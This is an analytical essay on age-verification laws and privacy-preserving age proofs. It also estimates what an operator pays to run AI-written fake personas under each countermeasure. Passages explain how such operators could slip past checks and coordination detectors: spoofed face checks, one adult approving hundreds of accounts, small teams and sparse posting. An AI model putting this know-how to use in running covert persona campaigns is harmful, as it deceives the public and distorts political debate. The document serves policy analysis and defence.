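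Guessing users' ages spares most adults a check but misses many children. Platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted 5 million under-16 accounts by early March, according to the Australian Government. Yet eSafety found that the share of under-16s with an account had fallen only from 52.4% to 42.1%. About half of Australian children had met no age check, according to a Biometric Update headline. In June the government said it would double the maximum penalty (The Straits Times, *Australia toughens kids' social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms*, 2026). Higher penalties give platforms a reason to check more people, including more adults. A separate code requires search engines to determine users' ages, according to the Australian Parliament, so age checks affect reading as well as posting.

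Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required "highly effective" age checks before a service shows pornography or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Reddit users could keep a pseudonymous account without a check, but had to prove their age to read some forums. The government has since announced a social media ban for under-16s. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* mentions the ban as a precedent for the European plan.

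The European Union may go furthest. Its Digital Services Act already requires platforms open to children to take proportionate measures to protect them (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed a minimum age of 15 for opening an account alone on many social networks and video platforms (*Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). The plan also covers app stores, games and AI services, according to Burt (2026, *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*).

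Platforms, including small services, would also have to check existing accounts. According to Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, they would have six months to establish whether each holder is under 15, and would then have to deactivate every account whose holder's age they could not establish. They could skip the check if they were highly certain that the holder was old enough, for example because of the account's opening date or a stored credit card.

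Neither shortcut would help Lamplighter. Her account is only two years old, so a child could have opened it, and a credit card would give the platform her name. She would have to prove her age or lose the account and the reputation she had built with it.

The proposal still needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). Meineck (2026) argues in *EU-Kommission spielt Gefahren für Grundrechte herunter* that the Commission's impact assessment plays down the risks to fundamental rights and ignores milder measures.

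#### The United States after Paxton

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law that requires a website to verify its visitors' ages if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the law burdened adults only incidentally and therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny. Under that standard, a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, would have required Texas to show that no method less burdensome to adults would protect children as well. She pointed out that adults would have to identify themselves to view material they have a right to see.

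About half the states now have similar laws for pornography. The ruling provides weaker support for age checks on political discussion, because the majority relied on the states' established power to keep sexual material from children. States have no comparable power to keep teenagers away from political debate.

State laws on social media have had mixed results in court. A Mississippi law requires platforms to verify the ages of people who open accounts. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let the state enforce it while a challenge continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the law was probably unconstitutional. Bluesky, a small social network, responded by blocking everyone in the state, including adults.

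Congress is considering a national bill, also called the KIDS Act. The House of Representatives passed it by 267 votes to 117 in June 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee advanced a rival bill in August (Campbell, 2026, *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues in *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online* (Mullin, 2026) that the House version would in practice force people to pass an age check to get online.

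### Three ways to prove an age

With document upload, the platform usually sends Lamplighter to an outside company. She photographs her identity card and then her face. The company checks that the card looks genuine, compares the two faces, reads the birth date and tells the platform whether she is old enough. The platform may learn nothing else, but the company now has her name, her face and the name of the platform she wants to join.

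Facial age estimation doesn't require the user's name. The user takes a selfie, and software trained on faces of known ages estimates their age. Some versions run entirely on the user's phone and send only the result, while others send the picture to a company that promises to delete it.

The software makes fairly large errors. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs on visa photographs. The best was wrong by 3.1 years on average, and errors were usually larger for women. Platforms can compensate by setting a higher bar, for example by accepting a selfie only from people who appear to be at least 25. The table shows the consequences if errors follow a bell curve with that average, though newer products may do better:

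| True age | Passes if the software must say 18 or over | Passes if it must say 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 20 | 70% | 10% |
| 25 | 96% | 50% |
| 35 | Over 99% | 99% |

The higher threshold stops nearly all 17-year-olds, but it also rejects nine in ten 20-year-olds, who then have to show a document. Repeated attempts weaken either rule. If each attempt were independent, a 17-year-old facing the lower threshold would have an 87% chance of passing at least once in four tries. The real figure would be lower because the same face tends to produce similar errors. Australian platforms let children repeat the same check until they passed, according to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*.

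The third method uses a digital wallet, a phone app that stores official credentials. The EU's version works roughly as follows:

1. Lamplighter proves her identity to an approved provider with an electronic ID, a passport or an identity card, the options listed in SCL's *European Commission sets out approach for age verification*.
2. The provider signs a digital statement that its holder is over 18 and sends it to her phone.
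3. A forum asks for proof that she is over 18, and she approves the request.
4. Her phone sends the statement, and the forum checks that the signature comes from a provider on the EU's list.

The wallet's basic identity data would be much worse for her. None of its eighteen fields shows whether someone is over 18, according to Reviery's *None of the EU wallet’s eighteen ID fields says you’re over 18* (2026). A forum that relied on this data would receive her full birth date, even if she withheld her name. In a town of 40,000 people with ages spread over 80 years, fewer than two people on average share a full birth date, so the mayor could identify her from the town's records. She therefore needs the separate age statement.

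| Method | What the platform learns | What the checker or issuer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Document upload | Usually only that she is old enough | Her name, birth date, face and the platform she is joining |
| Facial age estimation | An estimated age or a yes or no | Her face, unless the software runs on her phone |
| Birth date from a wallet | Her full birth date | Her identity, but by design not where she uses it |
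| Age statement from a wallet | That she is over the required age | Her identity, but by design not where she uses it |

### How a yes-or-no answer can identify someone

A statement that contains only "over 18" can still link Lamplighter's accounts. The provider's signature is a long string of digits unique to her copy, like the serial number on a banknote. If she shows the same copy to the town forum and to the forum for people with her illness, the operators of both receive the same string and can work out that the accounts belong to one person.

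The EU's technical specification for age checks has proof-of-age statements issued in batches, with a recommended batch size of 30. Each statement has a different signature and works with a different key on the user's phone. The phone uses each statement once and fetches a new batch when it runs out, so two forums that compare records find no match.

Even when signatures are issued in batches, a provider that cooperates with the forums can identify her. The provider can keep a list of the 30 signatures it gave her. If a forum hands over the signature that Lamplighter used, the provider can look up her name. The state could also demand both records and make the same match.

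A zero-knowledge proof prevents this because the phone never shows the signature. The phone proves only that it has a valid signature from an approved provider on a statement that the holder is over 18. The forum has no serial number to hand over, although her internet address or the time of her visit could still help identify her.

*Commission Recommendation (EU) 2026/1035* (2026) says that age checks should give only a true-or-false answer and have safeguards against tracking, including zero-knowledge proofs. The recommendation is not binding, and early versions of the specification relied on batches and left zero-knowledge proofs to be added later. The Future of Privacy Forum criticises the European Commission's approach for giving little technical detail. Users therefore need to know which version their country has adopted, because the app may look the same either way.

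#### What Europeans can use now

The Commission presented its age-check app on 15 April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *EU Tightens Grip on Big Tech with New Age Verification App* (2026). The app is a template with public code that each country can adapt. In April, the Commission asked member states to offer an age check based on it by 31 December, either as a separate app or inside a wallet. Only a handful of countries were about to release theirs at the time.

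The wallet has firmer legal backing because EU law requires every member state to offer one for free. Romania launched its wallet around the start of September, according to *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (Liang, 2026). But a country can launch a wallet before it offers an age statement to put in it. If platforms had to check everyone before these tools were widely available, many people would end up uploading documents instead.

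### Leaks and detours

In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had reached its customer support data through an outside contractor. The breach may have exposed pictures of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal against a decision about their age. Even a service that prefers to scan faces therefore collects identity documents when it misjudges users' ages and they appeal.

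The stolen support records also contained usernames and email addresses, so a thief could connect a pseudonym to a passport. For a pseudonymous user, that is worse than losing a card number. The Nate and Cyworld breach in South Korea had created a similar danger.

Identity-check companies can make the same mistakes on a larger scale. In February 2026 the news site Cybernews reported an unprotected database of about a billion personal records, including national ID numbers, which it attributed to the verification company IDMerit. The exposure does not prove that criminals copied the data, but the people affected could not have discovered it by checking the platform's own security.

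Many people avoid the checks by using a VPN, which lets a British user appear to be in a country without the rule. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, estimated that daily VPN use in the UK more than doubled after July 2025, from about 650,000 people to over 1.4 million in mid-August, before falling to around 900,000 by November. The increase also makes location labels such as X's warning that an account uses a VPN less useful, because hundreds of thousands of ordinary people have started using one.

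Some users respond to age-check laws by moving to sites that ignore them. David Lang and colleagues (2025) compared Google searches in American states that had passed age-check laws for pornography with searches in similar states that had not. Searches for Pornhub, which had either complied with the laws or withdrawn from those states, fell by 51%. Searches for its largest non-compliant rival rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. The study measured searches rather than site visits or VPN use, but the pattern suggests that strict rules can send some users to the companies least likely to protect their data. A political forum that checked identity documents might similarly lose its most cautious members to a less moderated one.

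### Why an age check lets a fake crowd through

Europe is building a way for every adult to prove facts about themselves, such as their age, so some politicians want to use it against manipulation too. Pedro Sánchez, for example, has proposed linking every social media account to the European digital identity wallet. The age checks themselves would do less against bots than their wide coverage suggests.

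Australia's system is particularly easy for a bot to pass because it flags users who seem young. A bot that poses as a retired engineer and writes about asphalt prices gives the platform no reason to ask for a selfie. If the platform did ask, the bot's operator could try an artificial face. In July 2025, British users got past Discord's face check by showing it a character from the video game *Death Stranding*. Platforms have reason to fix such failures, but image generators are improving too.

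The European proposal would cause operators more trouble. Requiring a platform to deactivate every account of unknown age would remove many idle fake accounts at least once. But the exception for old accounts would make those accounts more valuable, and large operators may already hold some in reserve. Operators could also recruit real adults to supply proof of age.

One adult might be able to open accounts for the whole crowd. Suppose the mayor's nephew is an adult and has the European app. Each of the 30 statements in a batch proves that an adult approved the request, so he can open 30 accounts with one batch and two hundred with seven. A provider might notice that he was fetching batches quickly, but it could not tell whether he was visiting two hundred websites or opening two hundred accounts on one. The forum would receive two hundred valid and apparently unrelated proofs.

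Better privacy makes this harder to detect. A company that checks documents and keeps records could notice the same passport number appearing two hundred times. With a zero-knowledge age proof, the forum cannot link the nephew's second visit to his first, and the same limit protects Lamplighter on her illness forum.

The EU's planned device checks would make it harder to run hundreds of copies of an age-check app on a server. The specification's public documentation lists services from Google and Apple that confirm an app is running unaltered on a genuine phone. Someone using a genuine phone could still pass these checks. In *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a contributor urges the designers to abandon the plan because of the dependence it would create. People who use phones without Google's software for privacy reasons could lose access to the age check.

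### Adding a limit on accounts

Designers could use age proofs to limit each person to one account by adding the forum-specific value that personhood credentials use. The forum would refuse a second account with the same value, so the nephew could open only one account instead of 200.

Limiting each person to one account would also require changes by the providers of age statements. The Commission plans to approve both public and private providers. Getting statements from three of them makes no difference to an age check, but it would let someone open three accounts unless the providers compared their records.

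There is a reasonable case for using government identity apps to count a forum's users. European governments already have records of most residents and are paying for the apps anyway. World ID would need many years to reach as much of Europe's population, if it ever did, and people would have to find an Orb and have their eyes scanned. If the law forces Lamplighter to prove her age to open an account, the same app could also give the forum a forum-specific value. This would let the forum count people without revealing any more personal details about her.

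But Lamplighter can decline a World ID and keep posting wherever it is optional. Under the Kids Act, she could not keep an account on a covered platform unless the platform knew she was old enough. Combining the two systems would, in practice, require most people who want to post to hold a personhood credential, although legislators would have approved only a measure to protect children. She would also lose the chance to return under a new name after an unfair ban, which an ordinary age proof allows. An issuer that refused to replace her credential could keep her off every covered platform where she had no account.

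There is already evidence for the warning that the purpose will expand. Sánchez has proposed using the wallet to make accounts traceable, and the American Social Security number came to be used for much more than pensions. Within a few years, age checks have spread from pornography to social networks and search engines, and the Commission now wants them for games and chatbots. Each extension may have a good reason, but together they increase the number of places where a government could affect what people can say by changing one app.

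Supporters could reduce the danger by keeping the two proofs separate. The age app would prove only age, and a forum that wanted to limit accounts would have to ask for a different credential, available from several issuers. People without that credential could still post, but perhaps not vote in polls. Parliament would then have to debate the account limit openly, including who could revoke a credential and how to appeal, before a child-protection law made the limit hard to refuse.

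## The cost of one fake crowd under each measure

At current prices, the mayor's two hundred invented residents would cost next to nothing, so a larger crowd is a better test of the measures. Suppose an operator wants to run 10,000 personas before a national election, each with its own account. One persona costs this much a month:

*a*/*L* + *r*

Here *a* is the price of an account that passes whatever check the platform applies, *L* is the average number of months the account lasts, and *r* is the monthly cost of running it. A $6 account that lasts three months costs $2 a month plus running costs. Identity checks raise *a*, and detection shortens *L*.

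### What accounts cost and how long they last

Most platforms send new users a code by text message, and vendors with racks of SIM cards sell the use of a number to receive it. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of these prices on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.26 with an American number, $0.10 with a British one and $0.08 with a Russian one. The average was $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are more expensive and people must show photo ID to buy them. Jon Roozenbeek, who helped lead the research, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

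The Cambridge team's attempts to open fake American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one big vendor and over 90% of the time with another, largely because platforms can recognise the virtual numbers that some vendors use. An operator who paid 26 cents for every attempt, including failed ones, would spend $1.24 per working account with the worse vendor.

Finished accounts vary far more in price. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), an annual test by a NATO-accredited research centre, found basic X accounts for little more than one euro cent. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) examined 38,253 accounts on 11 marketplaces, where the median asking price was $17 for an X account and $755 for a TikTok account. Many of these accounts came with thousands of followers.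 Sellers may accept less, but an account with a history and followers evidently costs far more than a basic one.

The NATO centre's experiment provides data for estimating *L*. The team bought fake likes, comments, shares and followers on seven platforms and identified 30,011 accounts that delivered them. Five weeks later, the platforms had removed 50.4% on average. If removals continued at a constant rate, an account would last about 1.6 months. The same calculation gives about three weeks on X, which removed 82%, and more than two years on TikTok, which removed 4%.

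These accounts were spam bots, and a careful persona might last longer. What an account does also affects how long it lasts. Beluri and colleagues found that 48% of the TikTok accounts they could track had gone inactive, compared with 19% on X, though some owners may have deleted their own accounts.

The running cost is the least certain of the three. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system that wrote posts with ChatGPT, added pictures or videos and published them without human help. For €10, an operator could generate thousands of images or hundreds of videos. The operator would also need some staff, and internet connections that keep the accounts from sharing an address. The estimates below assume that all this costs $1 per persona a month.

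### What each measure adds to the bill

| Measure | *a* | Monthly cost of 10,000 personas | Main assumption, besides *L* = 1.6 and *r* = $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message check, American numbers | $0.26 | $11,600 | Every verification works |
| Text-message check, Japanese numbers | $4.93 | $40,800 | Vendors have enough numbers |
| Real-name check | $5 | $41,300 | Accounts cost what they did in Jinzhong |
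| Location label | $0.26 | $31,600 | A local connection adds $2 a month to *r* |
| Public comment history | $17 | $116,300 | The operator buys older accounts at X's median asking price |
| Bot disclosure law or unmasking orders | $0.26 | $11,600 | The operator ignores them and platforms change nothing |
| Age check | $0.41 | $12,600 | An adult charges $30 to approve 200 accounts |
| Personhood credential, one issuer | $30 | $197,500 | Sellers accept the highest price reported for a World ID in 2023 |
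| Personhood credentials, three issuers | $10 | $72,500 | A seller enrols with all three for $30 |

The assumed running cost makes up $10,000 of the $11,600 at American prices. The campaign would cost $2,600 a month if *r* were 10 cents and $51,600 if it were $5. The order of the rows would stay the same.

Several of these prices could be badly wrong. A digital wallet locked to its owner's phone should be harder to sell than a Chinese login, for which there is already a mature market. The World ID price comes from a small early market, and an operator who suddenly wanted thousands of IDs would probably have to pay more. The Cambridge team found that verification prices rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the month before national elections, but not on platforms such as Facebook, where a foreign account can more easily pass as local.

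With credentials, the operator could find it harder to recruit sellers than to raise the money. If accounts last 1.6 months, he loses 6,250 of them a month. Each ban still applies to the seller after the account is gone, so he needs 6,250 new sellers every month, any of whom could talk to a journalist.

Identity checks and detection also reinforce each other, because the formula divides *a* by *L*. If a platform removed each persona after a week, the campaign's monthly cost would rise from $11,600 to $21,300 with 26-cent accounts, and from $197,500 to about $1.3 million with $30 credentials. With credentials, the operator would also need more than 43,000 new people a month. Faster removal would also make it expensive to lose $17 accounts with long histories, which people can build up without showing a document.

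### Detecting accounts that act together

A platform can look for coordination without asking who anyone is. Older methods look for matching text, matching links or posts that appear at the same time. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested these methods against campaigns written by a language model. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran in 2025, then added invented campaigns of five to twenty channels. Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, along with posts that promoted a fictional claim.

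In the table, a perfect detector would score 1 and guessing would score 0.5.

| What the detector compares | Easy case | Score | Harder case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Timing | Posts within five minutes of each other | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Meaning | Four campaign posts a day per channel | 1.00 | One vaguer campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

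Comparing meanings worked even when half the fake channels wrote in Russian and half in English. In the quiet campaigns, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake, even though the scores for those campaigns also look good. To catch 80% of the fake channels in the quietest campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the genuine channels, compared with no more than 0.3% for the louder campaigns.

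The detector made more mistakes on some groups of channels than on others. In the quiet campaign, it wrongly flagged about 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27% of channels aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. During the war with Iran, a simpler detector, which compared wording, wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. Some of these groups are too small for precise rates, but the pattern makes sense because channels that relay the same news agencies resemble one another. In the mayor's town, a parents' group that shared one leaflet could look coordinated for the same reason.

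Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran the campaigns inside a simulated Telegram where AI agents played the ordinary channels. Every detector failed there, mainly because the AI-written background was about 40 times more uniform than the real one. If people increasingly write their own posts with AI, genuine discussion could become harder to tell from a campaign. Some simulated channels also repeated the false claim, and the detector flagged many of them, so a platform could punish people whom a campaign had deceived.

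Detection still raises costs for an operator who avoids it by posting less. If each persona makes one campaign post a day instead of four, he needs four times as many personas to publish as much, which increases his monthly bill from $11,600 to $46,500.

Detection looks less effective in tests on real operations. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) used data from 26 known influence operations mixed with ordinary accounts. For each pair of accounts, they calculated the probability that two unconnected people would act so close together by chance. They then searched for groups whose members had unusually high scores with one another.

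The researchers' best single signal was two accounts reposting the same post. It reached a median F1 score of 0.62, against 0.39 for the best earlier method. F1 combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation with the share of the operation's accounts that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers gave the new method the number of operation accounts to look for, an advantage that investigators would lack.

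The search found a tightly connected group in almost all the data, whether or not that group was the operation. When the researchers combined seven kinds of behaviour, typically only 4% to 22% of the flagged accounts belonged to the operation, depending on which patterns they treated as chance. A platform that banned every such group would mostly ban ordinary users.

Iannucci and colleagues also derived limits on what detection can achieve. For small groups, a standard method finds *k* coordinated accounts among *n* accounts only if their signal exceeds about:

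√*n* / (*k* − 1)

The signal is the average amount by which the scores of pairs in the group exceed the score expected by chance. Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 101 needs a signal of at least 1 to be detected, but a group of 11 needs a signal of at least 10. An operator can therefore hide by splitting his personas into small teams that never act together, though a team of 11 can't flood a discussion. Combining several kinds of behaviour lowers the signal needed in theory, but it helped less in practice because different accounts took part in different activities.

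The known operations made little effort to imitate ordinary timing, which may be why platforms caught them. The results probably overstate how well detection would work against a careful AI swarm.

### Slowing new accounts and ignoring suspicious votes

Platforms can also stop fake accounts at registration. In the NATO centre's test, Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended automatically created accounts. The team could automate registration on TikTok and YouTube, but on X and Instagram it had to pay a service to solve CAPTCHAs. not.bot's *Problems*, published by a company that sells proof of personhood, cites LinkedIn's report that it stopped 80.6 million fake accounts at registration in the second half of 2024, a count that doesn't include accounts that got through.

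A platform could let new accounts post immediately but wait a month before counting their votes. If it removed accounts at the usual rate during that month, about 53% would survive, and the operator would have spent about $1.90 on each surviving account, including running costs. The campaign would cost $21,700 a month, nearly double the original amount. The real increase would be smaller, because idle accounts cost less to run and give a platform little to detect.

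The wait would also affect honest newcomers. If Lamplighter lost her account and opened another, the council might approve the paving contract before her vote on the forum counted. People who join because of a flood or a protest would have the same problem.

Ranking systems can limit a fake crowd's reach even if its accounts survive. If a platform ignored nine in ten of the votes cast by fake personas, the operator would need ten times as many personas for the same effect, at about $116,000 a month. The platform would have to detect the fake votes, and it would miss some and discount some honest ones by mistake. Honest users would keep their accounts but might never learn that their votes had stopped counting, so they would need a notice and a way to appeal.

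Removing accounts without cancelling their votes achieves much less. The Russian network VKontakte removed 96% of the fake accounts in the NATO centre's test, yet about 70% of the fake engagement remained after four weeks. The share remaining was 43% on X, 56% on YouTube, 79% on Facebook and 100% on Bluesky. Timing also matters because early votes attract later ones. Vendors delivered about 76% of their orders within three days, down from 96% the year before.

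### Action against vendors and access for researchers

Vendors are an attractive target because one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. The Record reported that in October 2025, police in Austria, Estonia and Latvia broke up a network that rented out phone numbers for opening fake accounts. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) lists seven arrests and five servers taken down. CyberScoop reported that police also seized 1,200 devices holding 40,000 active SIM cards. Europol linked more than 49 million accounts to the service.

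There is no good evidence yet that the raid raised prices for long. Other vendors can take over the customers, and laws in one country may only move the trade elsewhere. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors stopped offering Russian numbers but kept selling foreign ones. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and the Cambridge index could show whether it has any effect.

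Raising SIM prices would work better in theory. The campaign would cost three and a half times as much at Japanese prices as at American ones. But Japanese prices are partly the result of photo ID rules for SIM cards, which would tie Lamplighter's phone number to her name, as in China.

Tracing payments to vendors puts less pressure on ordinary users. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced ten cryptocurrency payments that the NATO centre had made to vendors, but could follow only four to the end because payment companies mixed many customers' funds. One vendor that appeared to be based in Russia had received about $265,000 at a single address in 26 months, or about $10,200 a month. That is less than the estimated cost of running 10,000 personas, even without an identity check. The vendor probably had other addresses, but a business of this size would notice a tenfold rise in costs.

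Outside researchers can find campaigns that platforms miss or prefer to ignore. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point out that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising revenue. They propose continuous detection with public audits, but warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish particular platforms. TikTok was the only company to discuss the NATO centre's findings with the team, and it removed the fake activity only from the posts the team had shown it.

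Audits could also check whose accounts a detector wrongly flags. The data needed for this could identify real users, so researchers should analyse it in secure systems and publish only totals, especially when the posts come from small political groups.

### Counting the honest users who leave

A measure can remove many fake accounts and still leave the fake crowd with a larger share of the discussion. Suppose a platform has 100,000 honest voices and 10,000 fake ones:

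| What the rule removes | Fake voices left | Honest voices left | Fake share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 100,000 | 9.1% |
| 50% of fake and 20% of honest voices | 5,000 | 80,000 | 5.9% |
| 10% of fake and 20% of honest voices | 9,000 | 80,000 | 10.1% |

Let *F* and *H* be the numbers of fake and honest voices, and *f* and *h* the fractions of each that the rule removes. Afterwards, the number of fake voices for each honest one is:

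(*F*/*H*) × (1 − *f*)/(1 − *h*)

This is lower than *F*/*H* only if *f* is greater than *h*, meaning that the rule removes a larger fraction of the fake voices than of the honest ones. If three-quarters of honest users refused to get a credential and left, the rule would have to remove more than three-quarters of the fakes to lower the fake share.

The operator can also replace the accounts he loses. In the second row of the table, he could buy 5,000 new accounts at 26 cents each for $1,300. The fake share would then be 11.1%, higher than before the rule, because the honest users would not have come back. A rule that drives honest users away has to make replacement accounts expensive as well as remove existing fakes.

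The count gives all honest voices equal weight, which hides the damage to dissent. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 honest users criticise the government, and the rule in the second row frightens away 800 of them. The fake share still falls to 5.9%, but the number of fake voices per critic rises from 10 to 25. The discussion has become worse for anyone trying to learn whether the government has done anything wrong.

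It can also make an unfair detector look excellent. If the error rates for the quiet Telegram campaign applied to these accounts, the platform would remove 8,000 fake accounts and 16,600 genuine ones. The fake share would fall to 2.3%, even though two-thirds of the removed accounts would be genuine and some political communities would lose far more members than others.

The calculation also leaves out how many people each account reaches and where the fake accounts post. It counts an influencer with a million followers the same as any other account. A few hundred fakes in one local discussion could outnumber everyone else there, while 10,000 scattered across a country might go unnoticed.

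### Three kinds of operator

A foreign state could probably afford any of the costs in the table. Even $1.3 million a month is about 1% of the spending on AI-generated political adverts that the Wesleyan Media Project counted before the American midterms. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge research, says that states often use their own closed infrastructure, so market prices may not apply to them. Recruiting thousands of local people without anyone noticing would be harder, which makes credentials a more serious obstacle than their price suggests. But a state could use fake experts, forged documents or sympathetic influencers instead of a crowd, as the most successful recent operations did.

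A domestic party with willing supporters may pay nothing for accounts. Its supporters live in the right place, have real names and histories, and can pass any identity or age check. Limiting each person to one account would help by stopping them from posing as more people than they are, but 2,000 of them could still let the party's AI write and post for them. Coordination detectors might catch this, but Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that genuine grassroots campaigns also tend to come in coordinated bursts. Rules on disclosing political spending and on lending accounts would be fairer to volunteers than a detector that penalized them for agreeing with each other.

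A commercial vendor is the easiest to put out of business. Its customers' payments have to cover *a*/*L* + *r*, and it needs payment services that investigators can sometimes trace. It can spread its costs by reusing SIM cards and personas across customers, but this gives detectors more behaviour to compare. If vendors disappeared, the mayor's allies would have to build their own crowd, and many local campaigns would probably not bother.

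### The measures compared

The costs in this table use the same assumptions as the earlier estimates. The burdens depend heavily on how a law or platform applies each measure.

| Measure | Cost it imposes | Campaigns it leaves untouched | Burden on dissent and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-name laws | About $5 an account at Chinese prices | States and parties with real recruits | High, because the platform or state can identify critics |
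| Unmasking orders | Little, since they work one account at a time | Foreign operators and accounts with false details | Low with a strict legal test, high if officials can easily obtain names |
| China's identity-linked internet | About $5 an account | The state's own commenters and buyers of verified accounts | Very high, because the state can trace most speech |
| Location labels | Perhaps $2 a month for a local connection | Domestic campaigns | Moderate, with most danger for exiles and people in small countries |
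| Public comment histories | About $17 for an older X account | Operators who prepared early and accounts that only vote | Moderate, because old posts help identify a pseudonymous writer |
| Bot disclosure laws | Legal risk for firms, almost nothing for covert foreign operators | Operators beyond the law's reach and posts a person has approved | Low, unless platforms make suspected bots show documents |
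| Personhood credentials | Up to $30 and a willing person for each account | Paid or willing participants, fake experts and influencers | Low if optional with several issuers, high if one issuer can exclude critics |
| Age checks | A few cents an account | Any operator with a few willing adults | Low with unlinkable proofs, high with document uploads |
| Identity wallets that make accounts traceable | Probably more than $5 an account | States and parties with real recruits | High, because a later government could use the link |
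| Coordination detection | Fewer posts per persona, or smaller teams | Quiet campaigns and lone influencers | Needs no names, but can silence like-minded communities |
| Waiting periods for new accounts | Up to about double the monthly cost | Operators with older accounts | Falls on newcomers and people who have lost an account |
| Ignoring suspicious votes | More personas for the same reach | Stories that influencers or news outlets spread | Honest users can lose reach without knowing it |
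| Action against vendors | Higher prices until other vendors step in | States with their own equipment and parties with volunteers | Low, unless it leads to identity checks for SIM cards |
| Access for researchers | A greater risk of exposure | Campaigns in private groups | Low in secure systems, higher if the data leaks |
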